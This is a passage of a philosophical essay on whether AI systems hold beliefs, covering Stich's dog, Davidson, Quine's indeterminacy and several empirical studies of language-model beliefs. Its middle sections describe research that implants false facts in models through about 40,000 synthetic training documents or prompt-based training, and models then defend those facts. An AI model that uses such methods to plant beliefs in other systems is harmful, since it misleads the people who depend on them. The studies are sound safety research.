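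There is another reason the first premise cannot apply to thoughts as it applies to words. Suppose Sita's word "bat" means the animal because her concept does. She cannot have given her concept that meaning by intending it, because she would already need a concept of the animal to have that intention. So some mental states must get their content in another way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe one such way when they say that implicit beliefs contain internal units that correspond to things and whose properties vary systematically with the properties of those things. Whether the assistant has such units depends on its workings and its connections to the kitchen, and one can investigate this without first deciding whether the assistant intends anything.

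Internal structure alone does not determine what those units represent. Some philosophers hold that "and" gets its meaning from the inferences people make with it, such as from "A and B" to "A". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the same pattern appears in an electrical circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on. Similarly, a pattern among a model's activations might match the relations between milk, cartons and refrigerators, but also those between things of a very different kind.

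Externalists would also consider causal connections, and the assistant has some. A carton affects the camera, the camera's description affects the model, and the model's state affects the grocery order. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rightly object that not every effect represents its cause. Spilled milk can leave a stain on the shelf, but the stain doesn't represent the milk. Unlike the stain, the assistant's state also guides reports, orders and recipe suggestions, which can go wrong if there is no milk. These connections give us a reason to assign the state truth conditions about what is in the refrigerator, but they may leave open whether the state represents milk or only white cartons on the middle shelf.

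## Is there a belief if nobody can state its content?

If nothing determines whether the household assistant's state represents milk or white cartons, perhaps the assistant believes nothing. Philosophers argued about dogs in much the same way in the 1970s and 1980s.

### Fido and the bone

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, imagines a dog, Fido, who watches his master bury a meaty bone, then goes outside and paws at the exact spot. The natural explanation is that Fido believes there is a meaty bone buried there and wants to get it. We explain people in the same way. If a man sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator and goes there some hours later, we say that he wants a beer and believes there is one inside. Since dogs and people are related and often behave alike, Stich finds it hard to believe that beliefs and desires could explain the man's behavior but not Fido's.

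The trouble starts with the word "bone". Fido knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear, and he could not tell a real bone from a plastic one coated in flavoured soy protein. Nobody could explain the difference to him either. If a person were that ignorant about bones, with no hope of learning, we would hesitate to say that he had any beliefs about them. The same goes for "meat", "yard" and "buried", and for almost any other word we might try. This suggests an argument:

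1. Any sentence we could use to say what Fido believes contains concepts that Fido lacks.
2. A sentence containing concepts that Fido lacks does not give the content of his belief.
3. So we cannot state the content of any belief of Fido's.
4. If we cannot state the content of a belief, there is no such belief.
5. So Fido has no beliefs.

Steps 1 to 3 concern what we can say. Step 4 draws a conclusion about what is in the dog, and the earlier steps don't support it.

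Stich puts the case against animal belief forcefully, but he does not accept step 4 as a general principle. He imagines a scientist of the future explaining to students a theory radically different from anything we know. We could not say what the scientist believes, and it would be perverse to conclude that the scientist believes nothing. (The scientist can at least say it to the students, so the case shows only that *our* failure proves nothing. Fido has no words of his own.)

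### Would more research help?

David Armstrong, in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), held that we can't state exactly what a dog believes because we don't know enough about its concepts. When we say that a dog believes its master is at the door, we use our own words to pick out the man and the door, without claiming that the dog thinks of them as we do. The dog has some concept of its own that picks out the same man. Armstrong thought animal psychologists might need generations to discover the exact content of the dog's belief, but he saw no obstacle in principle.

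Stich replies by supposing that the psychologists have finished. They have found a list of properties, covering shape, surface molecules, texture and so on, such that for any object *x*

\[ x \text{ falls under Fido's concept if and only if } P_1(x) \land P_2(x) \land \dots \land P_n(x) \]

We still can't complete the sentence "Fido believes that...". "There is a bone in front of him" is wrong for the same reasons as before, and "there is an object with properties \(P_1\) to \(P_n\) in front of him" is worse, because only someone who knew geometry and organic chemistry could believe that. Stich concludes that the difficulty lies in how we assign content. We are comfortable saying exactly what someone believes only if most of their related beliefs match ours, and research on dogs won't make Fido's beliefs match ours.

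This seems right about sentences that begin "Fido believes that". But we can still use the list to specify, for the most part, when Fido's state would be correct, just as an engineer can for a refrigerator's controller, which has no language. The list leaves out how Fido thinks of the object. It also counts anything that triggers his bone-recognising behaviour as falling under his concept, so it implies that he could never mistake something else for a bone.

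Stich worries that a belief whose content we cannot express would have no truth value, and that Fido's reasoning could then hardly be good or bad, since good reasoning leads from truths to truths. One answer does not require putting the belief into a sentence. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, cites a principle J. T. Whyte took from Frank Ramsey, that a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that the actions it leads to satisfy the believer's desires. On this principle, Fido's belief is true if digging at that spot would get him what he wants. Robert Brandom has criticised the principle as an account of truth, and it makes the content of Fido's belief depend on the content of his desire, which is no easier to state. Still, it offers a way to try to give a wordless belief truth conditions.

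Stich concludes that the question has no answer. Our ordinary idea of belief combines a role in producing behaviour with a content that somebody can express. The two normally occur together in the people around us, but a dog's states have the role without the expressible content, and he adds that an automaton's could too. Refusing to count the dog's states as beliefs would draw the line according to how closely a creature's beliefs resemble ours, a distinction no science of behaviour could use, while counting them means accepting beliefs whose content we cannot express.

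A chatbot, unlike a dog, will say that bones grow inside animals, that the ear contains bones, and that soy protein is not meat. If these outputs express beliefs, then by Stich's standard those beliefs are similar enough to ours for us to report them. The doubt is whether the chatbot has states that play the role of beliefs, which was easier to establish for Fido than the content of his beliefs.

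Richard Routley went further than Armstrong in *Alleged problems in attributing beliefs, and intentionality, to animals* (1981). He thought that many of the supposed difficulties arise from theories that model the mind on language, and he rejected the requirement that a creature's network of beliefs must match our own. In his opinion, a deeper cause was the conviction that humans differ in kind from other animals in a way that matters morally, a difference once attributed to souls and now to concepts. This may explain the argument's appeal, but it does not establish what Fido believes.

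### Davidson's dog

Donald Davidson discussed a different dog, in an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. The dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple, but the dog misses this and barks up the oak. Malcolm said that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson added that the oak was also the oldest tree in view. A person might believe that the cat went up the oak, or that it went up the oldest tree in view, and believe one of these things and not the other. It is hard to make sense of asking whether the dog believes the second as well as the first.

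One could say instead that the dog believes, *of* that tree, that the cat went up it. Davidson answered that the dog must still think of the tree in some way. As with the loaded gun, thinking of it as a tree would require related beliefs, such as that trees grow and can burn. He saw no way to tell whether a dog has such beliefs.

Davidson did not infer from this that the dog has no thoughts. He expressly rejected the idea that we cannot think what we cannot say, and he admitted that such considerations show at most that there cannot be *much* thought without language. His main argument was that a creature must have the concept of belief to have beliefs, and must have language to have that concept.

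Davidson used surprise to support the claim about the concept of belief. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, then find the pocket empty. Your surprise involves realising that your belief was false, so you have a belief about a belief. Davidson thought nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to such surprises. He connected the concept with language by arguing that people get the idea of an objective world by comparing their reactions to a thing with someone else's through communication. He conceded that he did not know how to show that this was the only way.

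Davidson's claim that every believer needs the concept of belief is also doubtful. If a dog digs for a bone, finds nothing and starts sniffing elsewhere, it has stopped expecting a bone in the old place. It may do this without thinking about its earlier expectation. Davidson could say that the dog is only startled, but then he needs to explain why being wrong, and changing course because of it, is not enough for belief. Even if his argument succeeds, it excludes dogs because they lack language. A system that uses language would fail his test only if its exchanges with people did not count as communication.

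Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, argues that Davidson never meant to deny that animals have thoughts, and that his arguments show only that we could never confirm that they do. That conclusion would be more cautious and easier to defend, but it is hard to reconcile with Davidson's stated thesis that a creature without language cannot have a thought.

### Too many translations

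No sentence seems to fit in Fido's case, but W. V. Quine described cases in which too many fit. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts joined together in the usual way, and a brief stage in the life of a rabbit. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at the parts and the stage. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to translate the word for "same", which could also be translated as "belongs with".

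Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation is that several complete translations of a language could fit everything its speakers say or would say, and still disagree with one another. Even a linguist who had all the evidence would find nothing that made one translation correct and the others wrong. If the same is true of what people believe, then several propositions fit all the facts about a believer equally well, which is called content indeterminacy.

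Gareth Evans objected that we can decide between translations by looking at how words combine. If "gavagai" meant an attached rabbit part, then "white gavagai" should apply to the white foot of a brown rabbit, but the speakers would presumably say it doesn't. A follower of Quine can answer by translating "white" as "part of something white". This saves Quine's thesis but makes the translation more contrived, and many philosophers think simplicity is a good reason to prefer "rabbit".

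In Quine's example, "There is a rabbit here" and "There are attached rabbit parts here" have the same truth conditions, since they are true in exactly the same circumstances. Anyone who identifies propositions by the circumstances in which they are true, as Stalnaker does, will say that the two sentences express a single proposition. The example is a problem mainly for those who think propositions are built out of concepts.

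### The missing keycard

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give a more ordinary case. Clara arrives at the office without her keycard and, when asked where it is, says she left it at home. Many propositions could describe her belief, such as that she left it on the bed, in a cupboard, on some flat surface, in a coat pocket, or some combination of these. Smith and colleagues doubt that there is any deeper truth about which of them she believes. They conclude that there may be limits to how specifically anyone can state the content of a belief, though such limits do not make beliefs meaningless.

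They compare this with the indeterminacy of translation, but it is a milder problem. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that Quine's thesis has almost nothing to do with Dennett's serious interests, although Dennett also thinks that thoughts have indeterminate contents. One can likewise doubt that Clara's belief is precise without accepting Quine's thesis about translation.

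The keycard case also has a simple reply. Clara believes that the card is at home but has no belief about where in the home it is, just as someone can believe that a thief took her bicycle without believing of any particular person that he took it. If the card turned up in the kitchen, nobody would say that her belief had been false. So "on the bed" was never a serious candidate for the content of her belief, and a belief can be unspecific without being indeterminate.

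This reply is correct, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the card is in Clara's car, parked outside her building. She may never have considered whether that counts as leaving it at home, and perhaps nothing in her mind or in her use of the word "home" settles it. The candidates are now "in the flat" and "in the flat or just outside it", which are true in different circumstances. People who want to say that Clara has a belief can still do so in at least four ways.

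### Keep only what the candidates share

One way is to attribute only what follows from every candidate. Parikh does this with a chicken that Ramsey described, which avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. We should not say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, but we can say it believes that eating them will have bad consequences. If we represent each candidate \(p_i\) by the set of circumstances in which it is true, the strongest proposition that follows from all of them is

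\[ p_1 \cup p_2 \cup \dots \cup p_n \]

For the bed, the cupboard and the coat pocket, this gives something like the belief that the card is at home. Clara said this, and it explains why she doesn't search her desk.

The main objection is that the shared part is always at least as weak as the weakest candidate. If the candidates include "in the flat" and "in the flat or just outside it", Clara counts as believing that the card is in the flat or just outside it. She is then right if the card is in the car, but the original difficulty was that nothing settled whether she was right in that case. Each further candidate can weaken the attribution again. The weaker sentence may also contain concepts that the believer lacks, and Stich could ask, for example, whether a chicken has the concept of a consequence.

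### Name the object

We can also describe a belief by the things it is about. *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible* (Richard, 2013) discusses Ruth Barcan Marcus's view that believing relates a person or animal to a state of affairs, a configuration of objects, properties and relations. As a dispositionalist, she required only that the believer be disposed to act in ways that would be appropriate if the state of affairs obtained, so a belief need not involve a sentence. In an example of hers that Parikh retells, a thirsty man and his dog react to a mirage in the same way, and it is hard to deny that they share the false belief that they are seeing water.

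On this approach, Clara stands in the relation of belief to the card, her home and the relation of being in:

\[ \text{Believes}(\text{Clara}, \langle \text{in}, \text{card}, \text{home} \rangle) \]

An observer can say this without knowing whether she pictures the card on the bed or thinks of it as the blue thing with the bad photograph.

But the way a believer thinks of an object can affect what she does. Suppose Clara's card is lying face down on her desk. She takes it for a colleague's and thinks her own is at home. She then believes of the same card that it is at home and that it is on the desk. This description makes her beliefs look absurd, and it doesn't explain why she walks past the desk to ask for a temporary pass. Richard adapts a similar case from Aesop. A dog carrying meat over a stream sees its reflection and snaps at what looks like a second piece. The dog believes of the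 same piece that it is in its mouth and that it isn't. To understand the dog, we need to know that the meat appeared to it in two different ways, and naming the object leaves this out. The mirage raises a further difficulty, since there is no water for the beliefs to be about.

### Use propositions as a scale

Davidson himself suggested a way to make indeterminacy harmless. We use numbers to keep track of temperatures, but there are no numbers inside a cup of tea. Different numbers can record the same temperature, because

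\[ F = \tfrac{9}{5}C + 32 \]

and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Nobody concludes that the tea has no definite temperature, or that it must really be one of the two numbers. Some features of the numbers also correspond to nothing in the tea. In Celsius, 20 is twice 10, but the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, so it means nothing to say that one is twice as hot as the other. Sentences might keep track of beliefs in a similar way. "At home" and "where she sleeps" could then be two ways of recording Clara's state, and there would be no reason to ask which was in her head.

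Richard makes a related comparison in his discussion of Marcus. A tree's rings indicate that it is a certain age. The proposition that the tree is that age is true or false, but the rings are neither. Likewise, a state of Clara's could have a place on a scale of propositions without resembling a sentence at all.

Physicists can say exactly which changes of scale make no difference to temperature, but no one has an equally exact rule for changing the propositions we use to describe a person. Without one, calling propositions a scale does not tell us whether the difference between "in the flat" and "in the flat or just outside it" is like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit or like the difference between hot and cold. It seems to be more like the difference between hot and cold, since Clara might check the car on one description and not on the other. Stich later held that ordinary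 reports of content are vague, vary with the context and are relative to the observer. Reports with those faults would still be of some use, but we would want to know how large the faults were.

Describing a belief may also take more than one scale. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes the content of a language model's belief, which is the prediction the model currently gives, from its weight, which is how many new observations that prediction is worth. In the paper's experiments, adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations could produce the same prediction as a record of past evidence, but without the weight. In two models with about eight billion parameters each, sixteen observations undid the installed prediction, whereas a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. Clara and her flatmate might both say that the card is at home, Clara because she remembers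 seeing it on the bed that morning and her flatmate because it usually is. A stranger's report of a card in the street would change the flatmate's mind sooner. Naming a proposition therefore records only part of a belief. This is compatible with the comparison with measurement, since physicists describe a gas by its pressure as well as its temperature.

Varied answers from a model do not by themselves show that its belief is indeterminate, because the variation may come from measurement error. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* treats a belief as a hidden quantity that each prompt measures with some noise. Similarly, a noisy thermometer can give several readings for a cup of tea at one definite temperature.

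### Allow contents that are not like sentences

Chalmers proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", whose contents need not be structured like sentences. A mouse with a map-like representation of the places around it, or a bee sensing its surroundings, takes the world to be a certain way, and its representation can be accurate or inaccurate. Theorists can specify the representation's content as a set of possible worlds or as a spatial structure.

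In *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, Beck (2019) doubts for a related reason that we can say precisely what animals think. He argues that there is plenty of evidence that they do think, for instance from Sarah, a chimpanzee whom scientists studied for most of her life. But he thinks the structure of their thoughts differs too much from that of our sentences for us to give more than approximations. If he is right, Sarah's thoughts may have been perfectly definite even though our sentences can't express them precisely.

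Clara's belief might be something like a map of her flat, shaded darker where she thinks the card is more likely to be. Suppose the shading gives 60 per cent to the bed, 25 to the coat, 10 to the rest of the flat and 5 to everywhere else. This explains why she says the card is at home, which has 95 per cent in total, and why she will look on the bed first, though no short sentence conveys both.

However, indeterminacy can return when we use maps instead of sentences. There may be nothing about Clara that makes it 60 per cent for the bed rather than 58, and the map must still either include the car or leave it out. Choosing a map is easier than choosing a sentence only if the facts about her determine the map more fully. The dissertation *Thoughts Animals Can Think* considers a version of the argument against animal belief, the "specificity argument", which holds that we cannot state the content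 of an animal's belief precisely enough for attributing one to make sense. It answers the argument using Stalnaker's possible worlds and a rival theory by Jon Barwise and John Perry, and favours the rival theory because possible worlds have significant problems of their own. Chalmers's proposal also covers the thermostat, so deciding whether Fido or an AI system has *beliefs* requires further conditions.

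### When is there no content at all?

A sceptic can fairly complain that all this makes belief too easy to attribute. Suppose a colleague says that Clara has a belief about her keycard, but that its content might be that the card is at home, that it is in the office, that someone has stolen it, or that she never had one. Whatever Clara does next will fit. Let \(A(p)\) be the actions we would expect from her if she believed \(p\), and let \(K\) be the set of candidates. The attribution then predicts only that she will do something in

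\[ \bigcup_{p \in K} A(p) \]

If \(K\) has no limits, this includes everything she could do, and the attribution explains nothing. Anyone who defends an imprecise belief therefore has to say what it rules out.

Davidson added that even successful predictions may not be enough. A person who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might predict a missile's behavior quite well by supposing that it wanted to destroy an airplane. Davidson thought the person would be wrong, because the beliefs and desires of the people who built the missile explain its behavior better.

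The causes of a belief can also limit the candidates for its content. Fido's belief about the bone has many causes, including the bone, the light reflected from it and the pattern on his retina. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that, on Davidson's view, the most basic beliefs are about their causes, and triangulation settles which cause counts. If two creatures react to the same thing and to each other's reactions, the cause they share is the bone, not the pattern on either one's retina. Davidson thought this required language, but one could accept that shared causes narrow down the candidates without accepting that only speakers have beliefs.

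Once there are limits, we can distinguish imprecise content from no content. We can call a belief true if every remaining candidate for its content is true, false if every remaining candidate is false, and unsettled otherwise. Clara's and Fido's beliefs are both imprecise, but each can be clearly true or false. Clara's is true if the card is on her kitchen table, false if she dropped it at the gym the night before, and unsettled if it is in the car outside. Fido's is true if there is a meaty bone under his paws and false if his master has dug it up and left the hole empty. It may be unsettled if someone has swapped the bone for the plastic and soy version.

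Now suppose that Fido pawed at the yard at random, regardless of what he had seen his master do, and behaved the same way whether or not he found a bone. Nothing would count as his being right or wrong about where the bone was, and there would be no reason to say that he believed anything about it. A better vocabulary would not help anyone state the content, because there would be none.

The assistant's state is more like the first Fido's. If it represents either milk or white cartons on the middle shelf, it is correct on both readings when that shelf holds a white carton of milk, and incorrect on both when the refrigerator is empty. It is correct on only one reading when the shelf holds only a glass jug of milk or only a white carton of juice. So if the state also functions as a belief in other respects, the assistant can be right or wrong about what is in the refrigerator even though nothing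 determines which of the two it believes.

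## What can behaviour show about what an AI system believes?

The family could test whether the assistant's state represents milk or white cartons by pouring their milk into a glass jug. If the assistant still left milk off the grocery order, that would be some evidence that its state represents milk. Interpretationists hold that this kind of evidence settles what a system believes, as far as anything does. But an order is evidence about belief only for someone who knows what the assistant is trying to achieve.

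### Beliefs, goals and actions

Smith and colleagues picture the method as a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions. If we know two of these, we can often make a reasonable guess about the third. But an action alone isn't enough to identify the belief and desire behind it. An assistant that leaves milk off the order may believe there is plenty of milk and want to keep the house supplied, or it may believe there is none and want to save money.

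Suppose the assistant has written "There is milk in the refrigerator", and we want to know whether it believes that there is enough for coffee or only that there is a puddle on the shelf. If a guest asks for coffee with milk, an assistant that wants to help will offer milk if it believes there is enough, and will apologise or order some if it believes there is only a puddle. If someone then asks it to list jobs for the cleaner, it will include the shelf only if it believes there is a puddle. Each request distinguishes the two beliefs because it gives the assistant a goal for which the difference matters.

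An assistant that offered milk and also listed the shelf might believe there was both a carton and a spill, or it might be going along with whatever each request suggested. One can test this by keeping the requests the same and changing what is in the refrigerator. Smith and colleagues recommend a similar approach for a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may intend its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation.

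### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder deal with unknown goals by stating a goal in many of their prompts. They tested nine language models in three domains, with 500 cases in each. In one domain, a model reads the profile of a patient from an American health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it judges which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

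Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about every case. Three of them ask how likely it is that, say, the patient has the disease. The model answers with a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and by choosing one of five ranges. The other 13 questions ask for a decision. One simply asks whether to screen the patient. The rest come in matched sets, such as:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least one third;
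- accept or decline a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise;
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy person.

Anyone who cares only about the average result should say yes to all of these if the probability is above one third, and no to all if it is below. The other sets use thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

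If a model has a settled degree of belief about the patient, a single number should account for all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call this hidden number \(z\), which ranges from 0 to 1. They used some of the cases to estimate how each kind of answer depends on \(z\). In new cases, they estimated \(z\) from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated \(z\) from the 13 decisions alone and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

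For decisions with a stated or implied threshold \(\tau\), they also fitted one formula for the chance that the model acts, for example by screening the patient:

\[ \operatorname{logit} \Pr(\text{act} \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)], \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln \frac{x}{1-x} \]

Here \(\alpha\) is a general leaning towards or against acting, and the slope \(\beta\) measures how sharply the model's choices change as its belief passes the threshold. Suppose the model's belief is 0.6, the threshold is one third, \(\beta = 4\) and \(\alpha = 0\). A belief of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1, which is three times the threshold's odds of 0.5 to 1. The odds that the model acts are 3 raised to the power of \(\beta\), or 81 to 1, a chance of about 0.99. With \(\beta = 1\), the odds would be only 3 to 1, a chance of 0.75.

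The predictions worked well for the most capable models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. One measure is how often the prediction ranks a pair of cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. These models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the hidden number accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models, such as Google's small Gemma 3 4B, scored much lower. Neither a second hidden number nor more flexible curves detectably improved the predictions.

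For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate even on a question type or domain that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. For weaker models, accuracy dropped considerably in these cases. Weaker models also treated equivalent questions differently. For instance, they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow a stated threshold. Smolin and Wilder think such models may still have degrees of belief but convert them into numbers and choices inconsistently, as people also do.

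They also found that simply asking the model is often enough. For the best models, a single request for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This is useful in the case of the household assistant, although the models tested had no reason to conceal anything.

The belief may belong to a particular run of a model as much as to the model. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case five times, without asking for a number, and then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which reasoning came before, so two runs of the same assistant could reach different degrees of belief about the same refrigerator. The beliefs of different runs were still related, because answers from one run helped to predict the decisions of another.

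### What the sixteen questions take for granted

Smolin and Wilder's test is good evidence that a model has a steady attitude towards something, but much weaker evidence about which proposition that is. They chose the proposition themselves, and all 16 questions about a patient mention chronic kidney disease. If a model's hidden number instead measured how much a doctor would worry about the patient's kidneys, the model would still give consistent answers and the predictions would still succeed.

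Sixteen questions that all asked about "milk in the refrigerator" would have the same weakness. If the assistant counted puddles as milk, it would do so in every bet and at every threshold. The requests for coffee and for a cleaning list are a better test because a different outcome matters in each. A version of Smolin and Wilder's method could use such requests to check whether one hidden number predicts the assistant's responses to both, or whether two are needed, one for drinkable milk and one for milk of any kind.

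The method also assumes that the model adopts the goal in the prompt. The fitted thresholds provide a check on this, and those of GPT-5.6 Terra were close to the instructed ones. But the scale of the hidden number comes from the model's own probability reports. If a model always understated its probabilities, the method would make its beliefs seem weaker than they are and the model seem unusually eager to act. Different combinations of beliefs and goals can therefore still explain the same behaviour, though stating the goal in the prompt rules some out.

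Every prompt tells the model to reason before it answers, which raises a further worry for a representationalist. The model might write "about 20 per cent" each time and then compare this figure with the threshold. Its decisions would then be consistent because they all followed from the same written estimate. That consistency is enough for an interpretationist, but a representationalist would still ask whether the model had any state with that content before it began to write.

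### Facts put there on purpose

Researchers can also try to give a model a belief and then see whether it behaves accordingly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this with 24 false facts, mostly using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Some were plausible claims about recent events, while others, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science.

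Stating a false fact in a single sentence did not settle what the model should believe. For example, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law leaves open whether a year on Earth would have a different length or something else would keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues therefore wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which each false fact was true. Like the philosopher's attempts with the milk sentence, these descriptions did not give a complete list of truth conditions, but they provided a basis for judging most of the model's answers. The researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either the true fact or the false one. This is reasonable when measuring how far the model has adopted the false fact, but someone who wanted to know whether the belief had definite content would look at those answers first.

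The study compared three ways of implanting a false fact in a model. The first was a persuasive prompt. The second, mechanistic editing, changes the parts of a model that seem to store a particular fact. The third and most laborious was to train the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the false fact were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

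To measure how deep the belief went, Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model used it in other tasks, how well it resisted challenge and, using probes, how closely it resembled genuine knowledge inside the model. For the cake fact, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating what the bakery spends on maintaining its ovens, none of which requires the model to repeat the implanted sentence. To challenge the belief, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the false fact, and had another model argue against that fact over four turns.

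Mechanistic editing mostly failed to make models believe a false fact. Models given the false fact in a prompt used it in other tasks but often gave it up under pressure. Training models on documents worked much better. For most facts, the trained models used the false fact in their work and defended it in argument, sometimes trying to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning hardly weakened the beliefs. One model recalled that 350°F was the common advice for cakes but still settled on the false figure of 450°F.

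The facts that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The law is about as clear as any proposition, so the uncertainty is about the model's attitude to it. We could say the model believes the law when doing physics but not when checking texts, or that it does not quite believe it. Both descriptions predict the same answers, so an interpretationist has no reason to insist that only one is correct.

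### Training to the test

Document training requires a new training run for each fact or set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead tried to train a single model to believe whatever fact appeared in a marked part of its prompt. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it relied on the fact and did not mention that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, a small model's answers met this standard 9 per cent of the time before training and 86 per cent after training on ten thousand other false facts.

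The original model often went along with a fact, but nearly always attributed it to the prompt. In Sperber's terms, this is at most a reflective belief, held inside a frame such as "the provided facts state that". Sutradhar and Roger wanted the model to use the fact without this frame. On some tests of indirect reasoning, their model performed nearly as well as models trained on documents about that one fact, but it abandoned the fact more easily than they did when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed.

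Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model directly for using the fact without naming its source. The model's scores improved on several tests, but the two concede that rewarding it directly makes the scores harder to trust, and that behaviour cannot show whether a model believes a fact or has only learned to follow it. An interpretationist might reply that believing a fact is just following it consistently enough. But when training has targeted a few kinds of question, consistency on those is weak evidence of consistency on others. The model's poorer resistance to push-back suggests that it followed the fact in a narrower range of cases than its best scores indicated.

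### Definitions without use

Unlike the toddler who fetches the milk, who can apply a word she cannot define, some language models can define a concept but fail to apply it. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and correctly, but when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme. On further questioning, it seemed to recognise this. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) use the example in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* to question whether tests made for people can show that a model understands a concept.

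They describe a way of understanding a concept as a function \(f\) that marks each relevant item, such as a definition or a poem, as right or wrong. Let \(f^*\) be the correct function and \(F_h\) the set of functions that people might have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions \(S\) for which

\[ \text{if } f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^* \]

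A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining haikus and when writing them, so asking a person for a definition is a good test. But a model may misunderstand concepts in ways that no person does. If it answers the keystone questions correctly and its interpretation \(f\) still differs from the correct one, \(f^*\), it has what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly only façades.

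Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to classify examples, produce its own and edit others. They report failure rates of 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. The models got about 27 per cent of the classifications wrong, but the researchers doubled this error rate because guessing would get half of the questions right, and they wanted a score of 1 to be equivalent to guessing.

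A critical forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three figures, but Mancoridis and colleagues say that they doubled only the classification scores. The post's stronger objections are that students memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human participants for comparison, so it does not establish that people who define a concept correctly would do much better than the models. Mancoridis and colleagues did try a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition, but the models' later answers were only modestly more reliable.

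The models also differed greatly in how consistent they were. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it whether the result was an example. Undoing a similar doubling gives an inconsistency rate of about 32 per cent for GPT-4o and fewer than 2 per cent for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. When a model's judgements contradict its own examples, an interpreter has little evidence of what it believes. A consistent model may still be applying the wrong concept, but that would be a reason to attribute different beliefs to it rather than none.

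These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer evidence is mixed. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to judge 4,618 definitions from an international standard, along with altered versions. Most of the models caught the altered versions but rejected many of the correct ones. Opus 4.6 instead often noticed a problem but accepted the definition anyway. Rejecting an official definition isn't always a misunderstanding, since a careful engineer might find some of them too loose. The experiment tested how models judge definitions, so it provides little evidence about whether they could apply the terms.

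*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) provides a closer parallel. It used "trap" tasks, which resemble problems that a model can solve but need a different method. Across nine configurations, the failure rate on traps ranged from 36 per cent for the weakest to 3 per cent for the strongest. One model correctly described a quantity in its notes as the average for a layer, but then used it in the calculation as a flow through the surface.

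*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that such gaps arise because language models learn separately to explain a procedure and to carry it out, with nothing to connect the two abilities. The fall from 36 to 3 per cent suggests that the gap can become quite small, though it does not refute this explanation.

A correct definition is limited evidence that a model grasps what it says. But a model that misapplies a term may still have beliefs involving it, as Burge's arthritis patient did. If a model otherwise uses "ABAB" reliably and can defer to people about the word, it might likewise believe falsely that its poem has an ABAB scheme. The errors count more against belief if they are so irregular that attributing any belief to the model, true or false, would not help predict its next answer.

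### Role-play, prompts and unknown goals

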